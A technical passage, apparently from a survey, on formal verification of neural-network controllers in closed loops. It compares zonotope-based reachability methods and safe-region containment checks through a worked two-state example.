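If the dynamics use only the range of u, as an interval, the check against ±2 fails after one step, even though the bounds on u are exact. The true range is −1.5 to 1.5. If u can take any value in it, whatever the state, then x1 + x2 + 0.5u + w1 can reach 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.1 = 2.85, and x2 + u + w2 can reach 1 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.6. The enclosure includes runs in which the state is (1, 1) and the controller pushes outwards with u = 1.5, whereas the network brakes there with u = −1.5.

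The remedy is to write the state and the control in terms of the same uncertain numbers. Each row of the table represents one of these numbers, and the columns show how strongly it affects each quantity.

| Uncertain number | x1 | x2 | z | u | next x1 | next x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Initial x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ε1, error of ReLU(z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.1875 | −0.375 |
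| ε2, error of ReLU(−z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| w1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| w2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Half-width | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.725 | 1.35 |

Applying the dynamics to each row gives the last two columns. For example, the first row gives 1 + 0 + 0.5·(−0.5) = 0.75. The resulting enclosure has half-widths 1.725 and 1.35 and lies inside the safe region. Its range for u is looser than the interval's (2.25 against 1.5), but its enclosure of the next state is much tighter because it preserves the braking effect of the control.

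A zonotope for u doesn't help if the method then discards the link between its generators and the state x. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, warn against computing the sets of Ax and Bu separately and taking their Minkowski sum. In the example, doing so gives half-widths of 3.225 and 3.35, which is worse than the plain interval.

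The exact half-widths are 1.35 and 0.6, so the relaxation still adds 0.375 in x1 and 0.75 in x2. All of this excess comes from losing another dependence, the one between ε1 and ε2. ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) always equals z, so ε1 and ε2 are equal in every real run and their contributions to u cancel. The relaxation allows them to differ because it handles each neuron separately. Some verifiers relax groups of neurons jointly to reduce this excess.

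The excess feeds back into later steps. At step 1, the true range of z is ±0.525, but the enclosure gives ±1.4625, so both neurons have almost the same error as before, with μ about 0.366. At step 2, the enclosure has half-widths of 1.93 and 1.69, compared with exact values of 0.9125 and 0.775.

| Step | Exact, x1 | Exact, x2 | Relaxed, x1 | Relaxed, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.6 | 1.725 | 1.35 |
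| 2 | 0.9125 | 0.775 | 1.934 | 1.694 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.556 | 1.916 | 1.829 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.348 | 1.989 | 1.896 |
| 5 | 0.386 | 0.290 | 2.107 | 1.994 |

The check fails at step 5, although the system has settled to within 0.39 of zero by then. The failure comes from the two neurons, which at every step add an error to u equal to half the half-width of z. That error widens z at the next step. Order reduction does not contribute, because the calculation keeps every generator.

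### Symbolic zonotopes

The table uses symbolic zonotopes, Trapiello and colleagues' term for zonotopes whose columns carry labels. Each label identifies one uncertain number, or symbol, between −1 and 1. To add two symbolic zonotopes, a program adds the columns with matching labels and keeps the others as separate columns. Subtracting a symbol from itself therefore gives 0, whereas subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2].

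Their method writes both the network and the nonlinear dynamics as affine expressions in such symbols, which preserves linear dependence as values pass from plant to controller and back. Many earlier methods used one tool for the plant and another for the network, and lost this dependence each time they passed results between the two. Trapiello and colleagues point out that a tool can bound a network accurately in isolation and still give coarse results when used in a loop.

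The extra work is small because the labels only determine which columns to add. Every unstable neuron and every disturbance increases the number of symbols, so the method needs order reduction, which breaks the link between the discarded symbols and the rest of the loop.

Labels also show where the width comes from. Of the 1.725 in the example, the initial state contributes 1.25, the disturbance 0.1, and the ReLU errors 0.375, which is the only part introduced by the method itself.

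### Polynomial zonotopes

Symbolic zonotopes record only linear dependence. The remaining methods enclose the ReLU more tightly, cut the initial set into pieces, or do both. The table gives the half-widths they produce after one step of the example.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control as a free interval | 2.85 | 2.6 |
| Zonotope with shared generators | 1.725 | 1.35 |
| Polynomial zonotope, quadratic | 1.5375 | 0.975 |
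| Constrained zonotope | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Hybrid zonotope (exact) | 1.35 | 0.6 |
| Zonotope, initial box cut at x2 = 0 | 1.5375 | 0.975 |
| Zonotope, initial box cut into quarters | 1.35 | 0.933 |

A polynomial zonotope multiplies its generators by products of uncertain numbers, such as α1²α2, as well as by single ones. It can therefore have curved edges and need not be convex. Applying a polynomial map to a polynomial zonotope gives exactly another polynomial zonotope, so a verifier can replace an activation function with a polynomial and needs an error term only for the difference between the two functions.

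For an unstable ReLU, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* uses the parabola that touches zero at L and passes through the point (U, U):

g(z) = U(z − L)²/(U − L)².

In the example, g(z) = (z + 1.5)²/6. The difference ReLU(z) − g(z) lies between −0.375 and 0, a range half as wide as with the linear relaxation. When the network subtracts one ReLU from the other, the squared terms cancel because both neurons depend on the same z. This leaves u = −z with an error of at most 0.375 in either direction, compared with 0.75 for the linear relaxation.

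The parabola fits well when L and U are about equally far from zero and loses accuracy when one is much farther away than the other. The main drawback is that the description grows in every layer, because squaring an expression with h terms produces up to h(h + 1)/2 products, so deep networks need it reduced after each layer. The method outperformed other methods on various closed-loop benchmarks. For smooth activations, a quadratic fitted to ten sample points usually gave tighter enclosures than a Taylor expansion.

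Xie and Alanwar examine why Taylor expansions enclose functions poorly over wide sets. A Taylor series matches a function at one point and converges only out to the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. For a sigmoid that switches within a width proportional to τ, the nearest singularities lie πτ from the real axis, so the series converges over a shorter distance when the switch is sharper. Beyond that distance, raising the degree makes the enclosure worse. Chebyshev polynomials don't have this limit because they approximate the function over the whole interval. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10^7 times as wide as the true range, while a degree-10 Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

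The gain applies to smooth functions that have such singularities. If the loop contains only polynomials, both bases give the same sets. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so some error remains for sigmoid networks at any degree.

### Constrained zonotopes

The linear relaxation encloses the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram of area −UL. The smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle with corners (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U), which has half that area. A zonotope cannot represent this triangle, but a constrained zonotope can, because it adds linear equations that the uncertain numbers must satisfy.

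Zhang and Xu build the enclosure of a network from these triangles. Each unstable neuron adds four variables and three equations, so a network with M neurons adds at most 4M variables and 3M equations. They then pad the state's generator matrix with zero columns until it lines up with the control's, and add the two matrices column by column. Symbolic zonotopes track the variables shared by the state and the control in the same way, but with different notation.

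In the example, the triangle makes the bound on x1 exact, because the largest next x1 occurs at the corner (1, 1), where z = 1.5. This is an end of the range, where the triangle leaves no error. The bound on x2 does not improve. Its worst case is the state (−1, 0.5), where z = 0 and the triangle is as tall as the parallelogram. The network returns 0 there, but the relaxation allows u = 0.75.

The added precision makes the computation slower, because finding the range of even one neuron now requires linear programs, whereas a zonotope needs only a sum. The safety check is also a linear program. Zhang and Xu also describe an exact version that splits the set at every unstable neuron and handles the two sides separately, but in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with each neuron.

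### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some of the uncertain numbers can take only the values −1 and 1. With n_b such binary variables, it is the union of up to 2^(n_b) constrained zonotopes. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) proves that hybrid zonotopes can represent a ReLU network without error.

The construction starts with one neuron whose input lies between −a and a. A parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a) contains the graph of the ReLU along its lower edges. A copy shifted down and to the left overlaps the original in exactly the flat part of the graph, and a copy shifted to the right overlaps it in exactly the sloping part. One binary variable selects the copy. The intersection of the original and the selected copy needs four continuous generators, one binary generator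 and two equations. Connecting the neurons of successive layers adds one equation per neuron.

The result describes the network as a set of pairs of inputs and outputs. It does not depend on the current reachable set, provided that a is large enough, so a verifier computes it once. At each step it intersects this set with the current reachable set and applies the dynamics. For a linear system with n state variables and a network with n_N neurons, Ortiz and colleagues show that the reachable set after k steps has

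n_g,0 + 4k·n_N continuous generators,

n_b,0 + k·n_N binary generators,

n_c,0 + k(n + 3n_N) equations,

where n_g,0, n_b,0 and n_c,0 are the numbers for the initial set. The theorem leaves out disturbances, but a Minkowski sum adds them exactly, with one more continuous generator per step for each generator of W.

The example has two states, two neurons and two disturbance generators. After five steps, the set is described by 52 continuous generators, 10 binary generators and 40 equations. It is exact, but it is a union of up to 1,024 pieces. With a 100-neuron controller, the description has 1,000 binary generators after ten steps. The description grows linearly, but answering any question about the set, such as how far it extends in one direction, requires solving a mixed-integer linear program. Each binary generator adds a binary variable to the program, and the solving time can grow exponentially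 with the number of these variables.

The number of binary variables also depends on how the set is built. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, cut the set at each unstable neuron and take the union of the two parts. Each cut turns n_b binary variables into 2n_b + 1, so ten unstable neurons produce 1,023, while Ortiz and colleagues need only ten. Zhang and Xu's safety condition is both necessary and sufficient, so when it fails, the system does reach the unsafe set.

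A verifier can also relax some neurons and encode the others exactly with binary variables. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the user limit the number of binary variables. They first bound every neuron's range, [L, U]. Stable neurons need no binary variable. They rank the unstable neurons by the area of their triangle relaxation, −UL/2, assign binary variables to those with the largest areas until they reach the limit, and relax the rest. A high enough limit gives the exact set. The ranking is a heuristic, since a neuron with a large triangle may have little influence on the state that is close to the boundary.

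### Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial set into pieces narrows the neurons' ranges, which tightens the ReLU relaxation, just as it tightens a linearisation remainder. The system is safe if every piece passes verification.

Cutting the example's box at x2 = 0 gives an upper half where z lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Both neurons are still unstable there, but their μ falls from 0.375 to 0.1875. Cutting at x1 = 0 instead lowers μ only to 0.3, because z depends twice as strongly on x2 as on x1. The half-widths after one step are then 1.65 and 1.2. With both cuts, z is never negative in the quarter where x1 and x2 are both positive, so no relaxation is needed there.

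Choosing the right cut matters because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Trapiello and colleagues use the labels to choose. Large entries for an initial-state symbol suggest cutting along it, and small entries for the error symbols indicate that a piece is already tight enough. However, splitting the initial set does not shrink the disturbances. New ones enter at each step, so over a long run they can make neurons unstable again, even if the initial pieces were small.

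Graphics processors have made it more practical to split a region into many small pieces, because the pieces are independent and can be checked in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that does not use zonotopes. For a function F that must be positive on a box, the verifier computes a linear function that lies below F everywhere on the box. If the minimum of that linear function is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once. F can include both the dynamics and the network, which preserves the control's dependence on the state within a step. But storing the result of each step as a box discards the relations between the state variables, so the wrapping effect returns.

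CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, applies the same idea to zonotopes. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it propagates zonotopes in batches on a graphics processor and splits the inputs and individual neurons. It also uses the specification to narrow the search to inputs that could still be unsafe.

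### Decision-tree policies

A learned controller can also be a decision tree, which compares one state variable at a time with a threshold and returns a fixed action at each leaf. Because the control is constant within a leaf, it needs no relaxation, and there is no dependence between state and control to lose. The only difficulty is cutting the reachable set along the thresholds.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies such trees with either boxes or zonotopes. The thresholds split a box exactly into smaller boxes, but enclosing the result of each affine step in a box adds overestimation that can build up over time (the wrapping effect). Zonotopes represent affine steps exactly, but each piece cut by a threshold has to be enclosed in a new zonotope. Zonotopes work better when the dynamics strongly couple the state variables, and boxes work better when the tree causes most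 of the fragmentation. To limit the number of pieces, the verifier drops any set that lies inside another set with the same action.

If a tree fails, VESPA traces the violating sets back through the preceding steps, uses the regions it finds as starting points for further training, and verifies the new tree. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the target was 200 verified steps. Before the extra training, no tree with a near-maximal average reward reached that target, and one passed for only 27 steps. The extra training raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, and two rounds achieved as much as ten rounds of the same loop without counterexamples. Earlier work on tree policies had verified 10 steps.

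In MountainCarContinuous, a car has to rock its way out of a valley, and the requirement was that it reach the goal within 200 steps. König and colleagues divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 intervals and represented the sets as zonotopes. In the standard task, the final tree was proved to meet this requirement from every starting position in 53 of 60 runs, whereas related proofs had covered 15 to 30 per cent of starting positions. The 60 runs are not independent, since they include a pruned and an unpruned version of each tree. Both tasks are deterministic, so these proofs do not cover disturbances.

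### How large the verified loops are

Most of the figures above come from researchers testing their own methods. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, provides a common set of problems and has a category for systems with neural network controllers. The category had three tools and ten benchmarks in 2023, and five tools and 12 benchmarks in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) ran on 12 benchmarks.

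The tools have become faster as participation has grown. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year, for instance for JuliaReach on TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating mass steadies a cart on a spring. The competition's plants run in continuous time, so the tools must also enclose the motion between samples. Their running times therefore do not carry over directly to the discrete loops treated here.

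Verifiers can handle much larger inputs when they check a network on its own than when they check it in a control loop. CORA's nine benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2025 included image classifiers for CIFAR-100, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers, though CORA did not necessarily solve every instance. Trapiello and colleagues describe closed-loop problems as having relatively few dimensions, which is why splitting the initial set is so common in these problems. Verifying a classifier takes one pass through the network, while verifying a control loop means passing the enclosure through the network at every step, with all the errors accumulated so far.

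*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods for verifying such loops into two groups. Propagation methods, which include all those based on ordinary zonotopes, handle more dimensions but lose precision. Combinatorial methods, which encode the network and the dynamics as one discrete search problem, are more precise but need far more computation. FABRIC shortens the time span that either kind has to cover. It computes sets forwards from the initial states and backwards from the unsafe and goal states, so a proof can combine a short forward run with a short backward one. On the paper's benchmarks, the new backward algorithms clearly outperformed earlier ones. To show that the system avoids an unsafe set, the backward computation has to enclose every state from which some disturbance could lead into that set, so it also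 depends on a sound enclosure of the network.

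## Checking a reachable set against a safe region given by inequalities

After computing an enclosure for a step, a verifier must check whether it lies inside the safe region. When the region is defined by linear inequalities and the enclosure is a zonotope, this check takes one sum per inequality and is exact for that zonotope.

### The row-by-row test

Let the safe region be the set of all x with Hx ≤ h. Row i of H is a vector ηi and represents the single inequality ηi·x ≤ hi. A zonotope with centre c and generators g1 to gp lies in the region if and only if

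ηi·c + |ηi·g1| + … + |ηi·gp| ≤ hi

for every row. The left side is the zonotope's support function in the direction ηi.

The condition is sufficient because any point x of the zonotope can be written as c + β1g1 + … + βpgp, with every βj between −1 and 1. Then ηi·x is ηi·c plus the terms βj(ηi·gj), none of which exceeds |ηi·gj|. So ηi·x is at most the left side of the condition, which is at most hi. This holds for every row, so x lies in the region.

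To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose the inequality fails for row i. Set βj to 1 where ηi·gj is positive or zero, and to −1 where it is negative. The zonotope contains the resulting point x because the entries of β vary independently. At this point, ηi·x equals the left side of the inequality, which is greater than hi, so x lies outside the region.

Wetzlinger and colleagues write the test in matrix form. It multiplies H by the generator matrix, takes absolute values, sums each row, and compares the result with h − Hc, without solving an optimisation problem. Each row of H needs one dot product per generator, so the number of multiplications is about rows × generators × dimension. For ten inequalities and 500 generators in five dimensions, that is about 25,000 multiplications.

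The test does not use the zonotope's facets, so converting the reachable set into inequalities first would be wasted work. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), a zonotope with p generators in n dimensions has up to twice as many facets as there are ways to choose n − 1 of the p generators. For 500 generators in five dimensions, the limit is more than five billion facets.

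### What form the two sets need

Only the safe region has to be in halfspace form, and engineering limits usually are. A bound on a position, speed or temperature is one row with a single nonzero entry, and a limit on a linear combination of variables is also one row. Redundant inequalities add sums to compute but don't change the result.

A safe region with a curved boundary has to be approximated by a polytope inside it. In the car example of Wetzlinger and colleagues, the acceleration may not exceed 11.5 m/s² in any direction, so the allowed accelerations form a disc. A regular 20-sided polygon with its corners on the disc's edge allows 11.36 m/s² in its tightest direction, so the approximation lowers the limit by at most 1.2 per cent.

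A safe region given by its corners is much harder to check against than one given by inequalities. Freund and Orlin proved in 1985 that deciding whether a polytope in halfspace form lies inside one in vertex form is coNP-complete. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) adds that this remains true even when the inner set is a cube, a very simple zonotope. A single point of the inner set outside the region proves that the set is not contained, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in some cases. The difficulty is that a region with few corners can have a huge number of facets, and the row test needs a sum for each facet. For example, in 20 dimensions the region |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ 1 has only 40 corners but 1,048,576 facets. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* notes that the running time is polynomial if the dimension is fixed, so regions given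 by corners can still be used for small systems.

A safe region stored as a zonotope raises a similar difficulty. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that deciding whether one zonotope lies in another is co-NP-complete.

The test needs only the largest value of ηi·x over the reachable set, so the set can take other forms. If the set is given as a list of corners, it is enough to compute ηi·x at each one. A polytope in halfspace form or a constrained zonotope requires one linear program per row, and a hybrid zonotope requires one mixed-integer program per row. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) shows that even testing whether a hybrid zonotope contains a given point is a mixed-integer problem.

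### The running example

The safe box has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with offset 2. All centres are zero, so opposite rows give the same sum, and we only need to compare the two half-widths from the previous sections with 2. For the relaxed zonotope with shared generators at step 1, they are 1.725 and 1.35, so the set lies inside the box. The last column of the table gives the largest factor by which each set can be scaled and still fit in the box. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) defines containment problems through this factor. When the region is given by inequalities and the zonotope is centred at zero, the factor is the smallest ratio of an offset to its row's sum.

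| Set | Largest x1 | Largest x2 | Inside the box | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, step 1 | 1.35 | 0.6 | yes | 1.48 |
| Relaxed, step 1 | 1.725 | 1.35 | yes | 1.16 |
| Relaxed, step 2 | 1.934 | 1.694 | yes | 1.03 |
| Relaxed, step 5 | 2.107 | 1.994 | no | 0.95 |
| Control as a free interval, step 1 | 2.85 | 2.6 | no | 0.70 |

All five answers are correct for the computed sets, but the two failures are false alarms about the system. They occur because the enclosures over-approximate the reachable sets. The containment check is already exact, so only a tighter enclosure would help.

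The signs of the βj from the proof help to tell a false alarm from a real violation. When the control is treated as a free interval, x1 is largest for the initial state (1, 1), the control 1.5 and the disturbance w1 = 0.1. Simulating the loop from that state with that disturbance gives only x1 = 1.35, because the network brakes there. Running one such simulation after each failed check takes little compute and may find a real violation.

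If every row of H has length 1, the largest amount by which a left side exceeds its offset is a good estimate of how far the set sticks out of the safe region. Wetzlinger and colleagues use estimates of this kind to choose the accuracy of the next attempt. They keep the new error bound between 10 and 90 per cent of the old one, so that each attempt is more accurate without becoming needlessly slow. If the rows have length 1 and the enclosure is known to lie within a distance ε of the exact reachable set, a violation larger than ε proves that the system is unsafe, because the exact set's support function is at most ε smaller than the enclosure's.

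For limits on single variables, the bounding box of a zonotope gives the same answer as the zonotope itself. When a limit combines variables, the box can fail even though the zonotope passes. Suppose the example also has to satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5, which limits where the vehicle would be one step later without control. The largest value of x1 + x2 in the relaxed set at step 1 is 2.075, so the set passes. In its bounding box, the largest value is 1.725 + 1.35 = 3.075, so the box fails. A verifier should therefore run the check before it reduces the zonotope to a box.

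### Keeping clear of an unsafe set

Suppose there is a wall at x1 = 2, and the designer wants the vehicle to approach it slowly. The unsafe set U contains the states with x1 between 1.1 and 2 and x2 between 0.3 and 2. The reachable set must not overlap U at all. Failing the containment test for U is not enough, since a set that is not contained in U can still lie partly inside it.

Write U as all x with Fx ≤ f. The zonotope meets U exactly when some β with entries between −1 and 1 satisfies

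F(c + Gβ) ≤ f.

These are linear inequalities in β, so a linear-programming solver can decide whether a solution exists. If none exists, the two sets are disjoint. Wetzlinger and colleagues solve a closely related program that minimises the distance between a point of the zonotope and a point of U. The minimum is zero if the sets meet, and otherwise it is the margin between them.

If the unsafe set is a halfspace η·x ≥ b, the zonotope misses it when the sum η·c + |η·g1| + … + |η·gp| is less than b. If the unsafe set is a polytope, finding one of its inequalities that no point of the zonotope satisfies proves that the sets are disjoint, but there may be none. The exact set R(1) contains points with x1 ≥ 1.1 and other points with x2 ≥ 0.3, and all its points satisfy the two upper limits of U, so none of the four inequalities separates R(1) from U.

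R(1) and U are still disjoint, because 2x1 + 3x2 is at most 0 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 on R(1) and at least 2.2 + 0.9 = 3.1 on U. Two disjoint polytopes always have a separating direction like (2, 3). The reachable set therefore lies in a convex safe region, a halfspace that excludes U, but this halfspace depends on the reachable set and may change at every step. The linear program searches over all directions at once.

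The relaxed set at step 1 fails this check because it contains points in U, such as (1.1, 0.767). The same set passed the check against the box, so whether an enclosure is tight enough depends on the requirement.

Solving a linear program takes far more operations than computing sums. Baotić, in *Polytopic Computations in Constrained Optimal Control*, estimates that a program with n variables and m constraints takes roughly n³m^0.5 + n²m^1.5 operations. At step 5, the relaxed set has 22 generators, and the program for U has 22 variables and 48 constraints, so solving it takes about 235,000 operations by this estimate. The check against the box takes 176 multiplications. It therefore makes sense to try the inequalities of U one at a time and call the solver only if none of them separates the sets.

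### Safe regions that are not convex

The rule about the wall can also be written as a safe region, the part of the box outside U. This L-shaped region is the union of two polytopes within the box, A with x1 ≤ 1.1 and B with x2 ≤ 0.3. If the row test shows that either polytope contains the reachable set, the system is safe at that step.

R(1) lies in neither A nor B, because it reaches x1 = 1.35, which A excludes, and x2 = 0.6, which B excludes. But it does not intersect U, so it lies in the union. Testing the pieces one at a time is sound but can reject a safe system. The "disjunctive containment" condition in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* has the same limitation, because it uses a binary variable for each piece to require that one piece contain the whole set. The encoding is useful when the set is an unknown in a larger optimisation problem.

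Baotić describes checking whether a union of polytopes covers a given polytope as computationally very demanding. His approach removes one piece of the union at a time from the given polytope. A point outside the first piece violates at least one of its inequalities, so the uncovered part splits into convex parts: the points that violate the first inequality, those that satisfy the first but violate the second, and so on. One linear program is enough to check whether a part is empty, and the method repeats the process on each nonempty part with the next piece of the union. The given polytope is covered if nothing remains at the end. In his tests, a depth-first version of this search outperformed mixed-integer programming.

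In the example, R(1) violates only one of A's inequalities, x1 ≤ 1.1. The part outside A has x1 ≥ 1.1, and the largest x2 on it is −0.233, so it lies in B. But with N pieces of m inequalities each, the search can branch up to m^N ways. Ten pieces with six inequalities each give about 60 million combinations, although most are usually empty.

The zonotope can keep its generators throughout this search. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) proves that cutting a zonotope with a halfspace gives a constrained zonotope with exactly one more generator and one more equation, so the cuts don't require computing the zonotope's facets.

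Another method avoids linear programs by halving a generator. The points with βj ≥ 0 form a zonotope with centre c + gj/2 and with gj/2 in place of gj. The points with βj ≤ 0 form a zonotope with the same generators and centre c − gj/2. The two may overlap, but their union is exactly the original set. Halving the generator (0.75, −0.5) of R(1) gives one zonotope with x2 at most 0.1, which lies in B, and one with x1 at most 0.6, which lies in A. Row tests are then enough to prove that R(1) is safe.

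This method works well here because A and B overlap. If they shared only an edge, a small zonotope lying across that edge would fit in neither, and the halving could go on forever. The pieces of a safe region should therefore overlap generously for this method.

Wetzlinger and colleagues avoided the covering problem for their car by triangulating the road boundary into convex polytopes and checking the reachable set against these unsafe polytopes instead of the safe region. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of unsafe polytopes, which can share edges without causing problems. The verification took 64 seconds and two refinements of the error bound.

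## Converting a zonotope into halfspaces, and what it costs

The row-by-row test needs the outer set as a list of inequalities, so if the outer set is a zonotope, the verifier has to compute the list from the generators. The outer set is a zonotope mostly in proofs over unlimited time. In *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, Kulmburg and Althoff mention verifying an invariant by checking whether the next reachable set lies inside the previous one, where both are zonotopes. The outer set is also a zonotope when a designer stores the safe region as one.

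The other reason to convert a zonotope into halfspaces is to intersect it with another set. In a hybrid system, the dynamics switch when the state enters a certain region, for instance when a thermostat turns on a heater. Only the part of the reachable set inside that region continues under the new dynamics, and this part is generally not a zonotope. Althoff and colleagues convert the reachable set into inequalities, add the region's inequalities, and enclose the result in a new zonotope. Constrained zonotopes avoid this conversion but require solving linear programs later.

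### From generators to inequalities

The algorithm computes each facet's normal from the generators parallel to that facet. The points of the zonotope farthest in a direction η form a face. At these points, every generator g with η·g ≠ 0 must have its β at 1 or −1. Generators perpendicular to η can take any β from −1 to 1 without changing η·x, so they span the face. A facet has n − 1 dimensions, so its normal η must be perpendicular to n − 1 linearly independent generators, which determine η up to its length and sign.

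The algorithm of Althoff and colleagues therefore goes through every set of n − 1 of the p generators. For each set it computes the n-dimensional cross product, a vector whose i-th entry is (−1)^(i+1) times the determinant of the matrix of chosen generators with its i-th row deleted. In three dimensions this is the ordinary cross product. Its inner product with any vector v equals the determinant of the matrix with v as its first column and the chosen generators as the others. If v is one of the chosen generators, two columns are equal and the determinant is zero, so the cross product is perpendicular to every chosen generator.

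Dividing the cross product by its length gives the normal η of a facet. The facet's offset is the support function in that direction,

η·c + |η·g1| + … + |η·gp|,

where the chosen generators contribute nothing because they are perpendicular to η. Zonotopes are centrally symmetric, so there is a parallel facet on the opposite side, with normal −η and offset −η·c + |η·g1| + … + |η·gp|. The algorithm adds both inequalities to the list and moves on to the next choice.

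Computing one normal takes n determinants of about n³ operations each, or about n⁴ operations in total. Its offset takes about np more. There are C(p, n−1) ways to choose n − 1 of the p generators, and each choice requires one normal and one offset, so the full conversion takes on the order of C(p, n−1)·(n⁴ + np) operations. For 30 generators in six dimensions, that is about 210 million.

### The running example

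Suppose the designer in the example restricts the safe region to the part of the box ±2 where x1 + x2 is between −3 and 3. The designer stores this region as a zonotope centred at zero with generators (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

In the plane, n − 1 = 1, so each generator gives one pair of edges, and the cross product of (a, b) is (b, −a). The table leaves out the division by the length and rescales the normals to whole numbers, which multiplies both sides of each inequality by the same factor.

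| Chosen generator | Normal | Sum of absolute inner products | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | \|x2\| ≤ 2 |
| (0, 1.5) | (1, 0) | 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2 | \|x1\| ≤ 2 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 1) | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3 | \|x1 + x2\| ≤ 3 |

The zonotope is the old safe box with the corners at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) cut off. The relaxed reachable set at step 1 has half-widths 1.725 and 1.35, and its largest value of x1 + x2 is 2.075, so it lies inside the zonotope.

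The inequalities make it easy to allow for the disturbance in advance. The Minkowski difference is the set of points around which the whole disturbance box still fits inside the outer zonotope. Althoff (2015), in *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes*, proves that this set can be found by keeping the normals and reducing each offset by the support function of the smaller set. In the example this gives |x1| ≤ 1.9, |x2| ≤ 1.9 and |x1 + x2| ≤ 2.8. If the undisturbed next state satisfies these inequalities, no disturbance in the box can push it out of the outer zonotope. Only the outer zonotope needs to be converted. In three or more dimensions the difference of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope, so inequalities are often the only exact description that a verifier can use directly.

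### How many facets there are

Each choice of n − 1 generators gives at most two facets, so a zonotope with p generators in n dimensions has at most 2·C(p, n−1) facets. The table uses this bound and also lists the memory needed for the generator and halfspace descriptions, at eight bytes per number.

| Dimension | Generators | Facets, at most | Generator form | Halfspace form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
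| 2 | 3 | 6 | 64 bytes | 144 bytes |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 264 bytes | 2.9 kB |
| 6 | 30 | 285,012 | 1.5 kB | 16 MB |
| 10 | 20 | 335,920 | 1.7 kB | 30 MB |
| 10 | 50 | 5,010,867,400 | 4.1 kB | 441 GB |

For a fixed dimension n, the bound on the number of facets grows roughly as p^(n−1), where p is the number of generators. In six dimensions, doubling the generators from 30 to 60 multiplies the bound by 38. If the order p/n stays at 2, each additional dimension multiplies it by almost four. With a fixed number of generators, the bound can fall as the dimension rises. A zonotope with ten generators has at most 504 facets in six dimensions but only 20 in ten, where it is a parallelotope.

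Černý (2012) points out in *Goffin's Algorithm for Zonotopes* that a method that is fast when given a zonotope's facets may be slow when it has to compute them first, because the number of facets can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of generators. He rewrites one such method, which finds a close-fitting ellipsoid around a polytope, to work directly from the generators.

### Dependent generators and flat zonotopes

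A zonotope reaches the bound when every set of n generators is linearly independent. Generators drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one, but those in a control loop often do not.

Parallel generators are the simplest case in which a zonotope has fewer facets than the bound allows. R(2), the exact reachable set of the example at step 2, has six generators, so the bound allows 12 edges. The generators point in only four directions, so the set has eight edges. The difference can be much larger in higher dimensions. A ten-dimensional box with 50 generators, five along each axis, has only 20 facets, but the bound allows about five billion.

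It is therefore worth merging parallel generators before the conversion. If gj = γgi, Althoff multiplies gi by 1 + γ and removes gj. This is correct only for positive γ; for negative γ the factor has to be 1 + |γ|, because otherwise two generators of equal length and opposite direction would cancel and the set would lose its extent in that direction. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* estimates that finding and merging parallel generators takes on the order of np² operations, which is negligible compared with a conversion.

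Generators can also be linearly dependent without being parallel. Appending a zero to each of the hexagon's generators, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and adding a fourth generator, (0, 0, 1), gives a hexagonal prism. The prism has eight facets, fewer than the bound of 12, because the three pairs of hexagon generators all span the same plane and so give the same top and bottom facets.

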